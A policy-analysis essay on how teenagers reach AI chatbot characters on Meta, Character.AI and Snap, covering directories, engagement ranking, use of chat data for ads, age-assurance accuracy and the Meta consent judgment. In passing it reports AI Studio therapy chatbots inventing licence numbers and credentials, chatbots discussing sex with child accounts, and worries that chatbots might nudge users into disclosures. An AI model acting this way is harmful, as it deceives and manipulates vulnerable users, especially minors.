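Unlike search, a directory offers characters to people who had none in mind. Instagram has one in AI Studio, Meta's tool for creating and finding user-made AI characters. In spring 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* found that some AI Studio chatbots talked about sex with accounts registered to children. A few days later, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, accounts registered to users under 18 got an error message instead of the directory, while adult accounts could still open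 it. Meta told the *Journal* that the newspaper's test was "so manufactured" that the use it described was hypothetical, but said it had taken further measures anyway.

The block shows that Meta could quickly restrict access to a directory by age. However, 404 Media tested the AI Studio page, and teenagers might still have been able to reach a character through its profile, a direct link or an existing chat. The test accounts also had accurate birthdays. A 14-year-old registered as 20 would have seen the adult version unless Meta had separately identified the account as a teenager's.

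### Profiles, labels and age rules for listing

An AI character's profile can appear wherever an ordinary one can, with a label to show that no person is behind it. Instagram has tightened its labeling of profiles featuring AI-generated people, a related kind of account. Lindsey Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles* reports that the label appears on the profile and beside the account name on posts, and that Instagram stops recommending such profiles if their creators leave it off.

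Losing recommendations is a sensible penalty because creators care about reach, and platforms could apply it to AI characters whose creators misstate the intended audience. Labeling a character as AI corrects the mistaken belief that it is human, but a label alone does not make the character suitable for a 13-year-old. The Reddit posts in the Drexel study suggest that young people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is.

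Reviewing user-made characters is harder. Whatever checks Meta applied to AI Studio did not keep out therapy chatbots that invented licence numbers and credentials. When 404 Media asked whether Meta moderated conversations with these chatbots, a spokesperson refused to answer. Even a thorough review before publication would have limits, because a creator may edit the character's instructions afterwards, and an update to the underlying language model can change every character at once.

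Platforms can set age rules for listing characters in broadly two ways. They can show minors every character except those that reviewers or automated systems have flagged, which preserves choice but lets each new character reach minors until someone notices a problem. Or they can hide every character from minors until the platform has approved it for their age. The second approach is safer for user-made characters, because creators can produce them faster than anyone can test them. However, it keeps teenagers from harmless characters that would have benefited them but have not been approved, and it disadvantages small creators, whose characters would probably wait longest. Under either approach, the platform should repeat the check whenever a character's instructions or underlying model change substantially.

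Meta has also placed controls on the conversation itself. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), the company announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters. It also said that it applies its teen protections to users it suspects are teenagers, even if they claim to be adults. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a new version.

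Blocking minors from the chat itself is more dependable than blocking any single route to it, because a teenager who follows a friend's link or finds the profile through search still can't start a conversation. But this block doesn't hide the character's public posts, and teenagers who keep seeing a character they can't talk to have a reason to register as adults. A platform therefore needs to restrict the listing as well as the chat.

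### Friends and advertisements

A friend can introduce a minor to a chatbot by sending a link to its profile, sharing a screenshot or adding it to a group chat. These introductions are hard for a platform to prevent, and they come with a friend's endorsement. A recommendation can also include instructions for misusing the chatbot, as happened with Lee Luda.

When someone shares a link to a chatbot character, the platform should check the recipient's age when the link opens, without telling the sender that the recipient is a minor. If it checks only the sender's age, an 18-year-old can share an adult character with a 15-year-old sibling. A group chat allows less control. My AI can respond in a group "as if it were another user", according to *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, an article from the law firm Anthony Collins. A parent who has switched off a teenager's private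 chat with an assistant might not expect that a classmate can still bring it into a group chat.

Whether minors see an advertisement for a chatbot depends on which age groups the platform lets the advertiser target. An advertisement for an AI character on the same platform can open a profile or chat where the platform's age restrictions still apply, but one for a separate companion app takes the teenager outside those restrictions. The platform can refuse to show advertisements for companion chatbots to accounts under 18, but this works only if its reviewers recognize the product, and a companion app can advertise itself as a game or a writing tool.

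### Account suggestions and the Meta consent judgment

Platforms have already had to deal with software that introduced children to unsuitable accounts. For years, Instagram's suggestions of accounts to follow included children's accounts suggested to adults. According to an internal Meta presentation from 2019, which the FTC introduced as evidence in its 2025 antitrust trial against the company, minors made up 7 percent of the accounts that Instagram suggested to adults in general. They made up 27 percent of those suggested to adults whose accounts Meta had classed as groomers, people who approach children in order to abuse them.

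This likely happens because such systems learn from behaviour. When an adult follows many children, the software predicts an interest in similar accounts, and ranking by engagement then supplies more of them. No employee had to decide to connect groomers with children. To prevent it, Meta would have had to make a deliberate exception and give up some of the new connections that account suggestions exist to create.

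On 26 August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the Meta consent judgment, the US federal court order that settled the states' child-safety case over Facebook and Instagram. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default. It has six months to make the changes, until around the end of February 2027. The judgment also covers account discovery, in sections II.E.1.f and II.F.1.

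Account discovery rules that assume a person is behind every account work poorly for AI characters. For example, a rule against suggesting adults' accounts to teenagers is hard to apply to an AI character because it has no age. If the platform used the persona's age, a creator could get around the rule by describing a flirtatious character as 17, which would be worse than an honest adult persona. Using the creator's age would block a mathematics tutor made by a 40-year-old teacher and allow a romantic character made by a 16-year-old.

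Rules based on suspicious behaviour work no better for AI characters. A platform might stop suggesting an adult's account after the adult has messaged many teenage strangers, or after several teenagers have blocked the account. A popular AI character talks to thousands of strangers by design, so a rule based on messages to strangers would flag harmless and harmful characters alike. Blocks and reports are more useful, but a teenager who enjoys an inappropriate conversation is unlikely to report it.

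Another common safeguard keeps teenagers' accounts out of the suggestions shown to adults. AI characters don't browse suggestions, but if the operator lets them send the first message, its software has to choose whom to contact, and that choice exposes teenagers in much the same way. A rule that covers only lists of suggested accounts wouldn't apply to that choice.

A workable rule would define AI characters as accounts that generate replies automatically, and would let a platform introduce one to a user only if it is approved for that user's age band. The rule would cover suggestions, search, directories, shared links, advertisements and first messages, and the platform would check again when a chat opens. Regulators could test compliance much as 404 Media did, by creating accounts with different birthdays and trying each route. They should include accounts that misstate the user's age but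 otherwise behave like a teenager's, since a test that uses only honest birthdays would miss these.

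## How do recommendation systems and chatbots affect each other?

A recommendation system influences which chatbots people come across, and what people tell a chatbot can influence what the system shows them next. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and advertisements to show them.

### Ranking characters by engagement

If a platform ranks its directory of AI characters the way it ranks posts, by predicted engagement, it will favour characters that people talk to for a long time and return to often. This disadvantages characters meant to be useful. A homework tutor that clears up a problem in three messages will score lower than a romantic character that keeps a user talking until midnight.

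If the platform ranks characters by everyone's engagement, adults who enjoy a sexual character push it up the list that a 14-year-old sees. The platform can avoid this by using only teenagers' behaviour to rank characters for teenagers, but teenagers may still spend the most time with characters that are bad for them. The ranking also gradually changes which characters are available, because creators who see flirtatious characters at the top of a directory have a reason to make more.

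### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the characters in a catalogue are unsuitable for minors, and that each of these draws ten times as much engagement as each of the others. Suppose also that the platform allocates impressions (single showings of one character to one user) in proportion to engagement, that every teenager has the same chance of being shown an unsuitable character, and that each impression is independent of the others.

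The unsuitable characters' share of impressions is their share of total engagement:

(0.005 × 10) ÷ (0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 1) = 0.05 ÷ 1.045 ≈ 4.8 percent

The chance of seeing at least one unsuitable character in 50 impressions is 1 minus the chance of seeing none. If every character got equal exposure, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. With engagement ranking, it is 1 − 0.9522⁵⁰, or about 91 percent.

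| How the platform hands out impressions | Unsuitable share of impressions | Average number in 50 | Chance of at least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally to all characters | 0.5% | 0.25 | 22% |
| By engagement, if unsuitable characters draw twice as much | 1.0% | 0.5 | 39% |
| By engagement, if they draw ten times as much | 4.8% | 2.4 | 91% |
| The same, after removing nine in ten unsuitable characters | 0.5% | 0.25 | 22% |

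The last row matters most for a platform that relies on moderation. Here, a filter that catches nine in ten unsuitable characters only cancels out the effect of the ranking, so teenagers get the same exposure as if the platform had removed nothing and shown characters at random.

The result depends heavily on the tenfold figure, which is a guess. Real systems also differ from the example's other assumptions. Many directories have room for only a few characters at the top, and if this one displayed only the most engaging 1 percent, half of that list would be unsuitable. Personalization would spread the impressions unevenly among teenagers. If a tenth of them received all the unsuitable impressions, about 24 of every 50 impressions they received would be unsuitable, and a platform that reported only the average would miss this concentration. An impression is only a chance to start a conversation,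 so the example can't be used to estimate how many teenagers would talk to these characters or come to harm.

### Private chats as public posts

Character.AI has combined a catalogue of characters with a social feed. In August 2025 it launched Feed, where users can publish characters, post chat snippets, share images and videos, and livestream their interactions, according to SlashGear's *How Is A Social Media Feed Going To Enhance Character.AI?*. Other users can remix or extend a post. They can also follow, like and comment, and the app had more than 20 million active users when Feed launched, according to ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named ‘Feed’*.

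Users share the chatbot snippets they find funniest or most shocking, and if the feed ranks by engagement, it then favours the ones that get the strongest response. Each post also advertises the character in it. The Tom's Guide article *Character.AI just launched an AI-powered social feed* pointed out that some snippets could be emotionally intense or suggestive, and that the company had not explained how strictly it would moderate them. Users could flag, mute or hide posts, but only after seeing them.

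Snippets are still easier to moderate than live chats, because the text is fixed. A platform can check each one before recommending it to teenagers. It would also have to check the character that the snippet leads to.

### Messages that a chatbot sends first

An unprompted chatbot message works like a recommendation with one item. The operator's software chooses whom to contact, when, and with what opening line. If developers tune those choices to get replies, the software may learn to send messages late in the evening or soon after a user has mentioned being lonely, without anyone planning it.

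Companies have a commercial reason to have chatbots message users first. An industry analyst suggested that Meta's chatbot could "dramatically boost engagement" by starting conversations based on earlier ones, according to EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). In the US Senate, the sponsors of the Youth AI Privacy Act (*119 S 4199*) list unprompted chatbot responses, frequent push notifications and typing bubbles among the "manipulative engagement features" that they believe create a risk of dependency in minors. The findings in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026) include compulsive use as a possible risk for users of any age. These findings explain why legislators want a law, but they do not measure how often chatbots message first or what happens when they do.

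Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults who use companion chatbots, and some described unsolicited sexual content as a harm they had already experienced. These accounts do not show the effect of chatbots sending the first message, because a chatbot can also produce such content in the middle of a conversation that the user started.

The simplest rule for minors would let a chatbot write first only when the user has asked it to, for example to send a reminder to revise for a test. Teenagers would lose little, since they could still open the chat whenever they liked. A weaker rule would cap the number of unprompted messages and ban them at night, but the company would still have an incentive to make each permitted message as hard to ignore as possible.

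### How Meta uses AI chats

Meta (2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to personalize what they see. In the company's example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Users can adjust their feed and advertising settings, but they can keep their chats out of the system only by not using Meta AI, according to *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025). The change did not apply at launch in the UK, the EU or South Korea, according to *Meta will use your AI chats to target ads* (Tom's Guide). Meta said it hoped to extend the change everywhere.

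Data also flows the other way. Meta uses information from across its products to personalize its AI, as Naidu noted in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025). This could create a loop in which a boy watches videos about building muscle, the chatbot treats this as one of his interests, he talks to it about his training, and his feed then shows him more such videos.

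Meta promises not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads, but it makes no such promise about posts. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may use specially protected information that people "choose to provide" to personalize content, though not ads. It is unclear whether a remark to a chatbot counts as information that someone has chosen to provide. If it does, a user who tells Meta AI about feeling depressed would get no ads based on that conversation but could get more posts about depression.

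The position of teenagers is even less clear, because Meta's October announcement does not mention them. In *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023), Meta had promised to use only a teenager's age and location to show them ads. If that promise still holds, it rules out using teenagers' chats to target ads at them, but it does not cover posts. When *Fortune* asked about young users, a spokesperson replied that teenagers start in the strictest setting of Instagram's sensitive content control, and that this was "no different for interactions with AI at Meta". That setting limits which posts Instagram recommends, but the reply does not make clear whether Instagram uses a 14-year-old's conversations to help choose among the remaining posts.

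Meta sorts teenagers' conversations with its AI into topics such as "Relationships" and "Health and Well-being" and shows parents who use supervision up to ten topics from the past week, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A recommendation system could use the same kind of labels, but nothing Meta has published shows that it uses them this way for teenagers.

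Critics object to the incentives as well as the loss of privacy. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told *Fortune* that Meta now had more reason to keep people talking, and that its chatbots might start nudging them to disclose things that make them easier to target. Meta replied that it would not put ads inside the conversations. Christy Harris, who manages the company's privacy and data policy, said that many people had assumed Meta was already using their chats this way. Even if they had, expecting a practice is different from agreeing to it, and a 13-year-old is less likely than an adult to have thought about it.

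On 30 October 2025, 36 organizations, including the privacy group EPIC, asked the FTC to stop the change before it took effect. They argued that a feed built to maximize engagement could reinforce unhealthy behaviour in minors. They also proposed that adults should have to opt in and that companies should never profit from minors' chats. The FTC had proposed in 2023 to bar Meta from making money from minors' data, with narrow exceptions, but had put those proceedings on hold. Meta introduced the change on schedule.

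### Remedies and their limits

Removing characters from teenagers' recommendations is the most direct remedy. Meta now lets under-18s chat only with Meta AI and has removed their entry points to AI Studio. Removing the whole category avoids the problem in the last row of the table, because the platform doesn't have to find each unsuitable character. But teenagers also lose the harmless characters, and teenagers whom Meta has wrongly classed as adults get no protection.

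A chronological feed orders posts by time, so engagement does not move a post up. Section II.C of the Meta consent judgment provides for such a feed as an option, which helps only the users who choose it. AI characters that can post could still crowd a chronological feed, because software can post as often as its owner likes. If the unsuitable 0.5 percent of characters posted ten times as often as the others, they would again take up 4.8 percent of the feed. Chronological order also works poorly in a directory, because listing the newest characters first would show teenagers the ones that people have had the least time to check.

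Section II.E.1.c of the judgment deals with repeated exposure to sensitive themes. Limits on repeated exposure address the uneven case in the invented example, in which a few teenagers see the same kind of material again and again. If a platform allowed at most one unsuitable character in every 50 impressions, the average in the example would fall from 2.4 to 0.9, but 91 percent of teenagers would still see one. The platform has to recognize a theme to limit it, and it may hold back posts about recovering from an eating disorder along with posts that encourage one. If the limit counts only posts, a teenager could reach it in the feed and then spend an hour on the same subject with a chatbot.

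Courts have so far largely left ranking systems alone. On 6 August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address harm to teenagers but refused the state's request to make the company redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). Critics of the consent judgment told Education Week (2026) that it leaves algorithmic recommendations, infinite scroll and autoplay untouched. That is accurate for the default feed, which Meta can still rank by engagement within the new limits.

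Keeping chat data out of ranking would break the loop at a different point. Some state bills in 2026 would ban companies from using what people type into a chatbot for advertising, and a smaller number would restrict training AI on minors' data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). A ban that covers only advertising would still let Meta use chats to choose which posts to show. Even if no chat data reached the ranking system, a teenager who talks to a chatbot about a breakup may then search for videos about breakups, and the platform could infer much the same thing from the search.

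A complete barrier would also block some protective uses. If a user tells a chatbot that she is 13 or that she has been hurting herself, the platform could use this to take harmful posts out of her feed. A one-way rule would keep that benefit by letting the platform use a minor's chat data to remove or lower recommendations, but never to raise them. The platform would have to limit the rule to a short list of dangerous themes. Otherwise, if a boy tells a chatbot he is gay, posts by gay creators might disappear from his feed.

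### Checking what teenagers see

The published tests of Meta's and Snap's chatbots recorded what the chatbots wrote or whether a page would open. They did not record which characters or posts the platforms recommended to teenage accounts, so their results cannot replace the invented numbers.

An outside audit could test whether chats affect recommendations by using pairs of test accounts. Both accounts would have the same teenage birthday, follow the same people and watch the same videos, but only one would talk to the chatbot about a theme such as dieting. If, across many pairs, posts about dieting became more common in that account's feed than in the other's, the chats would be the likely cause. To audit a directory of chatbot characters, testers would record every character it showed to teenage accounts and have reviewers judge each one.

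Such audits need a lot of impressions. If 0.5 percent of impressions were unsuitable, a tester who looked at 50 would find no unsuitable ones 78 percent of the time, and would need to look at about 600 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Test accounts also lack the long histories that shape real teenagers' feeds. Platforms already have better data and could publish the share of teenagers' impressions that went to characters later judged unsuitable, along with the share received by the most exposed 1 percent of teenagers.

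## How does a platform establish a user's age, and what do its errors cost?

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, and every method misclassifies some users. If the platform classes a minor as an adult, the minor gets whatever the chatbot offers adults. An adult classed as a minor loses features and may have to show a passport to get them back.

### Five sources of information about age

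The simplest method is to ask users for their date of birth at sign-up and apply the settings for that age. This collects very little data, but a child who knows the minimum age can enter an earlier birth year. Biometric Update reported that in Australia, nine in ten of the largest platforms were still not routinely confirming the ages that new users gave.

A platform can also predict age from behaviour and connections. Developers train a model on accounts whose ages they trust to find what distinguishes younger users, such as whom they follow, how old their friends are and what they write about. The model then estimates the probability that each remaining account belongs to a minor, and the platform chooses the probability at which it will act. Meta analyses users' text, interactions and images, according to Fortune (2026). Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce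 teen restrictions* describes how Meta uses such predictions to override some stated adult ages. Users don't have to do anything, so a platform can check hundreds of millions of existing accounts this way, but the model has little data on a new account. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* noted that Meta had published no error rates for its system.

Age predictions can also draw on outside records. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E*, from a trial for the Australian government, lists electoral enrolment, school year and transaction history among the usable signals. Some vendors look up an email address or phone number to see whether its history suggests that the user is an adult.

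Facial age estimation starts with a selfie or short video. A model trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The system compares the estimate with a threshold, sends the platform the result and deletes the image. It doesn't need to identify the person. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) found that a check typically took 40 seconds or less, and that two vendors could run it entirely on the user's device.

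For an identity check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. Many services also compare the portrait on the document with a selfie, since a teenager could otherwise use a parent's ID. This method is the most precise and also reveals the most about the user.

App stores and phone operating systems can send each app a signal of the user's age band, based on the age that the phone's owner or a parent entered when setting up the account. Meta has long wanted Apple and Google to provide this signal. One check could then serve every app on the phone, but the signal is only as accurate as the age entered, which may be unverified. It also fails when a child uses a parent's phone.

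### How accurate is facial estimation?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing public test of facial age estimation. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them on millions of government photographs of people whose ages it knows.

No algorithm can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Even the best ones in NIST's test would let through more than a quarter of 17-year-olds if the only requirement were an estimated age of 18 or over, according to Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *New York Office of the Attorney General’s Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)*. Operators therefore add a buffer. For a feature restricted to adults, they might require an estimated age of at least 25 and send everyone below that to another method of checking age. NIST calls this rule Challenge 25.

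*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of minors who pass at each age. The table uses the August 2025 update and shows one of the most accurate algorithms, the least accurate, and one from Yoti, a vendor that works with technology companies on age checks.

| Algorithm | Estimated age required | Aged 14 | Aged 15 | Aged 16 | Aged 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
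| Idemia (001) | 25 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Idemia (001) | 28 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Yoti (003) | 25 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Yoti (003) | 28 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 25 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 28 | 10.3% | 14.1% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Biometric age estimation is still changing. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest Challenge 25 error rate, at 1.7 percent, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

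A larger age buffer stops more minors but also rejects more adults. Raising the estimated age required to pass from 25 to 28 cuts the share of 17-year-olds whom Idemia's system wrongly accepts from 2.4 to 0.7 percent, but raises the share of adults it rejects from 13 to 19 percent. The adult averages give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so a platform with mostly young users would reject a larger share of its adults. In the Australian trial, Yoti's system wrongly rejected 53 percent of 18-year-olds, 32 percent of 20-year-olds and nobody aged 22 or over, according to figures that Rescorla and Cooper collected.

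A buffer helps much less at the minimum age of 13. If a platform admitted only children who looked at least 16, it would reject most 13-year-olds, and few of them have a photo ID to prove their age.

The technology is probably less accurate in practice than these results suggest. The photographs in the table come from immigration offices, where officials use a standard setup, and the algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings. NIST didn't test the effects of make-up or disguises. Vendors' own claims also need care because, as Rescorla and Cooper point out, some vendors may count any answer as a success, including one that classes an adult as a child.

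### Section II.A of the Meta consent judgment

The Meta consent judgment took effect on 27 August 2026, the day after the judge signed it, according to PPC Land. Within a year, Meta must apply at least one age assurance method to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states, and sort them into under-13s, 13- to 17-year-olds and adults. It must also consider age signals from Apple's and Google's app stores and operating systems.

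The judgment limits the U18 false positive rate, which is the share of 13- to 17-year-olds whom Meta wrongly classes as 18 or older. The limits are stricter for methods that Meta buys from other companies than for those it develops itself.

| Method | Deadline | Aged 13 to 15 | Aged 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | Within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | Within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Within two years | 5% | 10% |

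Under the judgment, Meta also gets a presumption of compliance when it uses a purchased method that has a current certificate and runs it as tested. It gets no such presumption for its own methods, as ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains. An accredited outside tester must examine every method each year. In an outside assessment quoted by PBS, the age provisions were "reasonably good" because they include measurement.

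New users get default protections until Meta has assessed their age. If Meta still hasn't done so after 14 days, it must treat them as teenagers, whatever birthday they gave, although those who say they are 18 or over get a separate set of protections. The digital rights group EFF (2026) thinks that adults with existing accounts who decline a check will probably be treated as teenagers too, but it finds the text unclear. Meta might be able to confirm that many of them are adults without asking them, for instance if their Facebook account is more than 18 years old.

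Meta must also limit repeated attempts at an age check and watch for people who have got around one. If someone who passed as an adult later behaves like a teenager, Meta must ask for another check, and a user who refuses counts as a teenager under the judgment.

Meta must give people it wrongly classes as minors a clear way to appeal and a timely decision with reasons. The judgment doesn't define "timely" or limit how many adults Meta may misclassify.

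#### Detecting children under 13

Meta has also agreed to build a model that predicts which users are under 13. It has a year to develop, train and test a prototype. From the second year, it must use the model across all accounts. In the second and third years, it must also set itself a "reasonably achievable" target for enforcement and explain any shortfall to an independent auditor.

Training such a model requires data about young children, but the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) makes companies liable if they collect personal data from under-13s without a parent's consent. Platforms have long said that this stops them from gathering the data they need to find those children, while some child-safety experts call the argument a distraction, according to Knauth and Jones. The participating attorneys general therefore gave up their COPPA claims over data that Meta uses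 solely to detect and remove under-13s. Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on this release of claims.

The weak point is that Meta chooses the target. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, raised a similar problem with another US court order against Meta. A company that sets its own threshold for flagging accounts has a commercial reason to set it high so that it bothers few genuine users, but a high threshold will miss many children. The consent judgment adds an auditor and yearly targets, but no minimum detection rate.

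#### Deleting the data

As soon as Meta knows a user's age status, it must queue for deletion any data it collected solely to check age. It must then delete the data within "a reasonable period", which the judgment does not define. The same rule covers data that an outside vendor collects.

Meta may keep data from users under 13 that it needs for the detection model. It may also keep records of which age-check method a user went through for as long as it needs them to spot circumvention. It must delete those records within 90 days of no longer needing them. The rule doesn't apply to stated birthdays or the final classification as a teenager or an adult.

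The word "solely" greatly limits the deletion rule. A selfie that someone takes for an age check should be deleted, but the rule does not appear to cover the posts, likes, friendships and viewing habits used to predict age from behaviour, because Meta already collects them for other reasons. Meta can therefore keep years of this data.

### New York's accuracy rules

From 25 January 2027, New York will limit how often age checks on platforms with personalized feeds can mistake children for adults. A method may class as adults no more than 0.1 percent of children aged 0 to 7, 1 percent of those aged 8 to 13, 2 percent of those aged 14 and 15, 8 percent of 16-year-olds and 15 percent of 17-year-olds, according to Biometric Update. It must also detect at least 98 percent of attempts to get around it. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that an accredited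 third party must certify each method every year.

The narrower bands reflect how error rates vary with age. In the NIST table, every algorithm passes far more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds, so a single error ceiling for a wide band lets good results at one age hide bad results at another.

New York's figures are hard to compare with Meta's because Meta's ceilings exclude minors who get around a check. New York's basic standard excludes inconclusive results, but a second standard includes them and uses the same percentages. The 98 percent figure is also less exact than it looks, because the result depends on which tricks the tester tries. A test that mostly has people hold printed photographs up to a camera would provide little evidence about teenagers who use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another state.

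Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* criticizes New York for testing each method separately. If a 17-year-old can try two methods that each wrongly pass 10 percent of 17-year-olds, and the methods' errors are unrelated, the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, even though both methods are within the limit. Meta's ceilings also apply to each method separately, so limits on repeated attempts need to count attempts across all methods.

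### How many minors the ceilings would miss

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the ceilings. Suppose a platform has 10 million users aged 13 to 15, 10 million aged 16 to 17 and 180 million adults. Also suppose that it checks each user once, its errors are exactly at the ceilings, and it wrongly classes 10 percent of adults as minors.

With bought methods, the number of minors in the adult group is:

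(0.03 × 10 million) + (0.10 × 10 million) = 1.3 million

The adult group also contains the 162 million adults whom the platform classified correctly, for a total of 163.3 million accounts. About one in 126 of these accounts belongs to a minor.

| Ceilings | Missed, aged 13 to 15 | Missed, aged 16 to 17 | Total | Share of the adult group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought methods | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 million | 1 in 126 |
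| Meta's own, first year | 700,000 | 1,400,000 | 2.1 million | 1 in 78 |
| Meta's own, second year | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 million | 1 in 109 |
| New York (equal numbers at each age) | 167,000 | 1,150,000 | 1.3 million | 1 in 124 |

New York's ceilings allow almost the same total number of errors as the ceilings for bought methods, but little more than half as many missed 13- to 15-year-olds. That distribution of errors is better for a chatbot that can talk about sex.

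The assumption about adults hardly affects the adult group. With bought methods, one account in 139 there would still belong to a minor even if the platform classed every adult correctly. The assumption matters much more in the teenage group, where 18 million adults would join 18.7 million real teenagers and hold almost half of the accounts with teenage settings. A platform that relaxes its messaging rules between "teenagers", or lets them share a chatbot in a group, would bring together strangers of very different ages. Many of those adults would be 18 or 19, and some would appeal, but an adult looking for children could also enter a teenage birthday, which none of the ceilings account for.

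### Consequences for an adult mode

Some operators may want to offer adults a chatbot mode with sexual role-play or fewer restrictions on other subjects. If everyone in the example's adult group could use it, the 1.3 million minors wrongly placed in that group could use it too, even if the purchased age checks fully met the judgment's standard.

The true number would probably be higher, because the ceilings exclude circumvention. If another 5 percent of all the teenagers got around the check, for instance by having an older sibling take the selfie, the total would rise to 2.3 million, or one account in 71. Teenagers who want the adult mode have the most reason to try. Minors in the adult group might also be more likely than adults to turn the mode on. If they were three times as likely, about one in 43 of its users would be a minor, not counting circumvention.

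An account's age class is therefore a reasonable basis for time limits or feed settings, where a mistake does limited harm, but a poor basis for unlocking sexual conversation. The platform could keep the adult mode off for everyone and ask for a stronger age check when somebody requests it. In comments on New York's rules, EPIC (2025) proposed the same approach for personalized feeds, so that platforms would check only people who want them. If a tenth of the example's 180 million adults requested the adult mode, 18 million would face the stronger check.

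If that check wrongly passed 5 percent of minors, and all 1.3 million tried it, 65,000 would get through. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two face scans would make related ones, since a 17-year-old with a full beard may fool both. Predicting age from behaviour and also checking an identity document would work better than repeating one kind of check. The platform should also act on what users tell the chatbot. If someone in the adult mode mentions being in ninth grade, the platform should close that mode and check their age again.

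### Objections and replies

#### Privacy

EFF mainly objects that the judgment makes everyone, including adults, undergo an age check and gives adults nothing in return. It also objects to ten years of monitoring for signs that users are younger than they claim. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, welcomed the new tools for families but warned of risks to everyone's privacy and free expression.

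EPIC disagrees with EFF about age assurance itself. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), EPIC argues that treating children and adults differently online is sometimes necessary, and it supports age checks that collect little data, delete it promptly and are audited regularly. The trade body for age-check companies says a quick age estimate with a buffer is enough for the vast majority of adults.

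Better technology could narrow this disagreement. A phone can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or birthday. Rescorla and Cooper want New York to require this once phones widely support it. Zero-knowledge proofs would not change how platforms predict age from behaviour, which requires no proof from the user.

#### Breaches

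In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside vendor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the vendor had used to review appeals about age. Prompt deletion reduces this risk, and checks that run on the user's own device reduce it further, but a document is still at risk while it waits for review.

The Discord breach is also a reason for caution about large buffers. Raising the required age keeps out more minors but sends more adults to a second check. If that check uses an identity document, the platform or its vendor holds more images of the kind that leaked.

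#### Unequal errors

Facial age estimation makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In NIST's August 2025 figures for Yoti's newest algorithm, about 12 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia passed as 25 or over, compared with 2 percent of boys born there and 0.6 percent of boys born in Eastern Europe, so the girls lose protection more often. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports that the typical error, averaged over several algorithms and ages 14 to 30, ranged from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women. Aliya Bhatia of CDT has also warned about errors for trans and nonbinary people and for people whose disabilities affect their appearance.

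NIST's May 2026 update found that the gaps are shrinking, and EPIC notes that the judgment requires systems to work across diverse groups. But the numerical ceilings are averages for each age band. A method could pass 12 percent of 16- and 17-year-old girls and 2 percent of boys and, with equal numbers of each, average 7 percent, which is within the 10 percent limit. To prevent that, regulators would have to publish or cap the rates for each group.

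#### People without documents

Identity checks shut out people who have no suitable document. A survey that Rescorla and Cooper cite found that about 15 percent of Americans aged 18 and 19 lacked a valid government photo ID in 2020, as did 4 or 5 percent of those in their twenties. Face scans also reject the youngest adults most often, so the same 18-year-old can fail both checks. Email checks failed for 11 to 25 percent of adults under 30, according to one vendor's own figures.

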